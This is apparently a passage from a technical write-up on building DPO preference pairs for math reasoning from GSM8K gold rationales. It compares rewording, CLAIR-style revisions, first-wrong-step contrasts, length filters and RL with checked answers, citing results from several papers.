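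For GSM8K, a program may be able to make wrong answers from the gold rationales with less compute than a model would need. The raw solutions contain each calculation in double angle brackets, so the program could change one operation, recalculate, and replace the result wherever later steps use it, leaving the wording alone. It would have to discard edits that produce impossible values, such as half a clip or a negative number of children, because these could also give away the wrong answer. It would also have to tell apart two quantities that happen to have the same value.

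In all these variants, the policy trains on correct and incorrect reasoning only in the gold writers' style, so it may not learn to prefer correct reasoning in its own style. The same-style comparisons above can test this if they include the policy's style. When the two sides are very similar, training again risks making both less likely, so the log-probability of the gold side is worth tracking.

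### Gold content in the policy's words

Another approach gives the policy the question and the gold rationale and has it restate the solution in its own words. If the final answer matches, the new text becomes the chosen response, and one of the policy's own wrong answers becomes the rejected one. STaR, an earlier self-training method that Pang and colleagues describe, is similar but gives the model less help. When the model's answer is wrong, it receives only the correct answer as a hint and tries again to write a rationale.

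The best evidence for this idea is indirect. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared two sources of correct solutions for SFT on new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote one set, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the other after SFT on the first. With one solution per problem, a fresh copy of the small model scored more than 1 point higher when trained on the small model's solutions than on the stronger models' solutions. Training on up to four of the small model's solutions per problem worked about as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to twice as many problems.

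Setlur and colleagues think the smaller model's text is easier to fit, so training on it involves less memorising. The base model did give this text a higher likelihood. But the smaller model solved the problems itself instead of rewording a solution it was given, and SFT had already taught it some of the stronger models' style.

The closest case for DPO is safety training. Li and colleagues tested two kinds of chosen response, human-written refusals and refusals the SFT model produced with a system prompt instructing it to refuse. They adopted the model's own refusals because training on them taught it to refuse unsafe requests without the side effects of the human-written ones. They give no figures for the comparison, and a refusal is much easier to rephrase than a chain of arithmetic.

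Rewording requires at least one extra sample per problem. The main risk is that a model that can see the answer can write steps that don't lead to it. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which the solution correctly concludes that Betty needs $5 more for a $100 wallet, but also claims that she needs 100*2 = 200 dollars. When they deliberately mixed such steps into correct solutions, SFT on the result produced a worse model than the one that wrote the solutions. Continuing to add self-written solutions to a fixed set of problems also eventually raised the error rate on GSM8K, which they attribute to the same kind of step.

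The rewording prompt also leaves a cue. Text written with the solution in view probably has fewer false starts and might even mention "the given solution". If the wrong answers also go through a rewording prompt, with the wrong draft in place of the gold rationale, both sides are rewrites of a supplied text.

### Revising the policy's own answer

Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, corrects the policy's own answer instead of changing the gold side. The policy's original answer is the rejected response. A stronger model is instructed to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible, and the revision is the chosen response.

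Their experiment includes a method similar to the gold-rationale recipe for comparison. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preferred responses for 32,000 chat prompts. In one dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised the policy's answer. In another, it answered from scratch, and nobody compared the two responses. In a third, it only judged which of the policy's two answers was better.

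The table gives the change in score on MixEval-Hard, a test of hard questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints. The two figures in each cell are for the test's June and August 2024 versions. Overlap is the share of distinct tokens in a pair that appear on both sides.

| Pairs | Overlap | SFT on the chosen side | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over own answer | 43% | −0.9 / +0.9 | −1.7 / +2.8 | +2.9 / +4.4 |
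| GPT-4 Turbo's answer over own | 24% | +0.5 / +2.7 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| Own answer over own answer | 39% | −0.9 / +2.6 | +0.6 / +2.7 | 0.0 / +2.2 |

APO-zero is a loss from the same paper. For implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),$$

which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. DPO only asks for a difference between them.

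Training with DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions scored 5 to 7 points higher than training with DPO on answers the same model wrote from scratch. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss uses any difference between the two sides, and that most differences in the revised pairs were improvements. With the answers written from scratch, SFT beat every contrastive loss they tried. The same problem is a risk with gold rationales, which also come from an outside author who never saw the rejected response.

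Revision's advantage over the policy's own judged answers is less clear. With plain DPO, revisions were 2 points worse on one version of the test and equal on the other. They scored higher than the judged answers with APO-zero and with a version of KTO adapted to pairs. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best of 18 checkpoints on the June test, and the average gain across those checkpoints was 2.9. The test questions come from many sources, including GSM8K and MATH, so the result provides little evidence about arithmetic in particular.

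Revising each pair requires one call to a stronger model and leaves some of that model's style in the answer. In the paper's example, the policy counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that has three. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened answers by an average of 966 characters, compared with 341 for the policy's own judged pairs.

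For mathematics, the reviser could receive the gold rationale and the policy's wrong solution, then correct the first mistake and whatever depends on it, leaving every other sentence unchanged. Comparing the final answer with the gold answer would provide a check on the revision. Step-DPO found that self-generated corrections trained the policy better than outside ones, so the policy may be the better reviser when it can make the corrections.

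### Contrasts at the first wrong step

To avoid penalising the correct steps before a mistake, one has to know where a wrong solution first fails. To find this point, Setlur and colleagues cut a wrong solution after each step, let the model continue from there several times, and estimate how often it can still reach the right answer. Let $Q_i$ be that success rate after step $i$. The value of step $i$ is the change it makes, $Q_i-Q_{i-1}$, known in reinforcement learning as its advantage.

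Suppose the policy solves Natalia's problem 95 percent of the time when it continues from "Natalia sold 24 clips in May", but only 5 percent of the time after "so she sold 48−24 = 24 clips altogether". The second step lowers the success rate by 90 percentage points, so its advantage is −0.90. In training, the rejected response is the solution cut off after the first step with the lowest $Q$, and the chosen response is a complete correct solution.

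Standard DPO on whole solutions did no better than SFT in these experiments, even after tuning $\beta$, and got worse as the number of problems grew. DPO with rejected responses that stop at the bad step matched SFT on about eight times as many problems. By the paper's fitted curves, eight times the data cuts the error rate by only about 27 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH, but that is still a substantial gain from problems the model already had.

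With eight wrong solutions per problem, an average of 4.57 steps per solution and five continuations per step, one problem takes about 180 continuations. All of GSM8K would take nearly 1.4 million.

The truncation is also a cue, because the rejected side never states an answer and a classifier would spot that at once. The policy gains less from this cue than a classifier does, because after SFT it already finishes its solutions. In a cleaner design, both sides share the same opening and differ only in the next step, and the policy generates both steps. Setlur and colleagues prove that for pairs of this kind, sampled in the right proportions, DPO has the same ideal result as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. Their main experiments use the truncated version, which takes less compute.

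They also found a case in which such pairs were useless. In a toy task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, the method worked when it started from an early or well-timed SFT checkpoint, but not from one that had memorised its training data. Someone who plans to run DPO after SFT should therefore stop SFT before the model memorises the gold rationales.

### Length filters and normalised losses

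Length is the easiest difference to control, and developers often start with it. Liu and colleagues limit the ratio of the two lengths to 1.5. This limit would remove the pair in the earlier example, where the rationale has 60 tokens and the draft has 160, a ratio of 2.7.

A limit on the length ratio doesn't control which response is longer. If the gold rationale is always a little shorter than the draft, say by a quarter, every pair passes and a classifier given only the lengths can identify the gold rationale every time. A better filter balances the two directions. In an invented example, the chosen response is shorter in 850 of 1,000 pairs and longer in 150. Keeping all 150 pairs where it is longer and 150 where it is shorter, with length differences of similar size, makes length useless as a cue but discards 70 percent of the data.

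Filters can also miss part of the text. Liu and colleagues compare only the final answers, but their models write out their reasoning first, and the loss sums log-probabilities over the entire response. The reasoning can therefore differ in length by any amount. They had a reason to ignore this, since the models have low, medium and high effort settings and the judge was told not to penalise the resulting differences.

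A length-normalised loss tackles the sum itself. It divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens, so the margin becomes

$$m=\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}.$$

If training changes every token's log-probability by the same amount $d$, the margin is $\beta d-\beta d=0$, so the policy gains nothing by making all text less likely. SimPO also drops the reference model. A policy trained with these losses can still learn to favor short answers, as Su and colleagues showed when they used SimPO to train for brevity.

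Normalising also gives less weight to mistakes in long answers. A wrong total in a 160-token draft counts for less than half as much as the same mistake in a 60-token one. Liu and colleagues chose not to normalise and relied on the filter.

Cheng and colleagues show that a rule favouring longer text can make models less likely to give short answers when they are required. SFT had damaged their models' reasoning, and the 8-billion-parameter model left its reasoning block empty in 64.5 percent of samples. They therefore favoured longer text when choosing pairs and required the chosen final answer to be longer than the rejected one. DPO restored the reasoning, but on a benchmark that asks for a single letter, the share of answers consisting only of a letter fell from 70 percent after SFT to 10 percent after DPO. In a test on Hong Kong law, the larger model's score dropped from 89.29 to 77.38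 because 29 of its 84 responses didn't begin with a letter. The developers traced this to their selection rule.

With gold rationales, the same length rule would discard nearly every pair whose rejected side is a wordy draft. The few remaining pairs would teach the policy to write more, which may help a model that skips steps. Either way, a length rule acts as a second preference label on every pair it keeps. Even perfectly matched lengths would remove only one cue, and Wang and colleagues' safety models hardly improved when the average lengths matched.

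### When to use SFT or reinforcement learning

Plain SFT on the gold rationales is a better choice than DPO when the policy has never trained on them, solves few of the problems, and the only wrong answers available come from an unrelated small model. SFT takes a few passes over the data, needs no rejected answers, and can't reward the policy for avoiding the small model's style. Pang and colleagues gained 8 points from SFT, slightly more than from plain DPO on far more text.

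SFT helps less once the policy writes better solutions than those in the dataset or has already learned the rationales. Lahlou and colleagues gained less than a point from it on GSM8K. At that stage, the most useful part of a gold rationale may be the final answer.

Reinforcement learning with checked answers uses only the final answer from the gold rationale. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the gold one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Because the policy writes all the solutions, authorship can't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

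Sampling both right and wrong solutions from the policy works only on problems that it sometimes solves. If the policy writes eight solutions and each is right with probability $p$, the chance of getting both kinds is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. That is 99 percent when $p=0.55$, 34 percent when $p=0.95$ and 8 percent when $p=0.99$. For a strong current model, most GSM8K problems would yield no pairs. Problems that the policy never solves also yield none, but their full rationales can be used as SFT data or as a source of opening steps from which the policy can finish.

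Cheng and colleagues ran all three methods in turn. The larger model's average on a Cantonese benchmark was 74.36 before this training, 61.90 after SFT, 64.17 after DPO and 73.16 after reinforcement learning. These figures overstate the difference in problem-solving, since part of the recovery was in the ability to answer in the required format. The reinforcement learning reward also included terms for the length of the answer and of the reasoning, so a developer can introduce a length preference with this method too.

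The whole reinforcement learning stage took 1,256 GPU-hours, compared with 115 for DPO. But its first part, which used only the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, took 33 GPU-hours. If the policy solves a fair share of the problems and a program can check the answers, a short reinforcement learning run is probably a better use of the dataset than pairing its rationales with a small model's mistakes.
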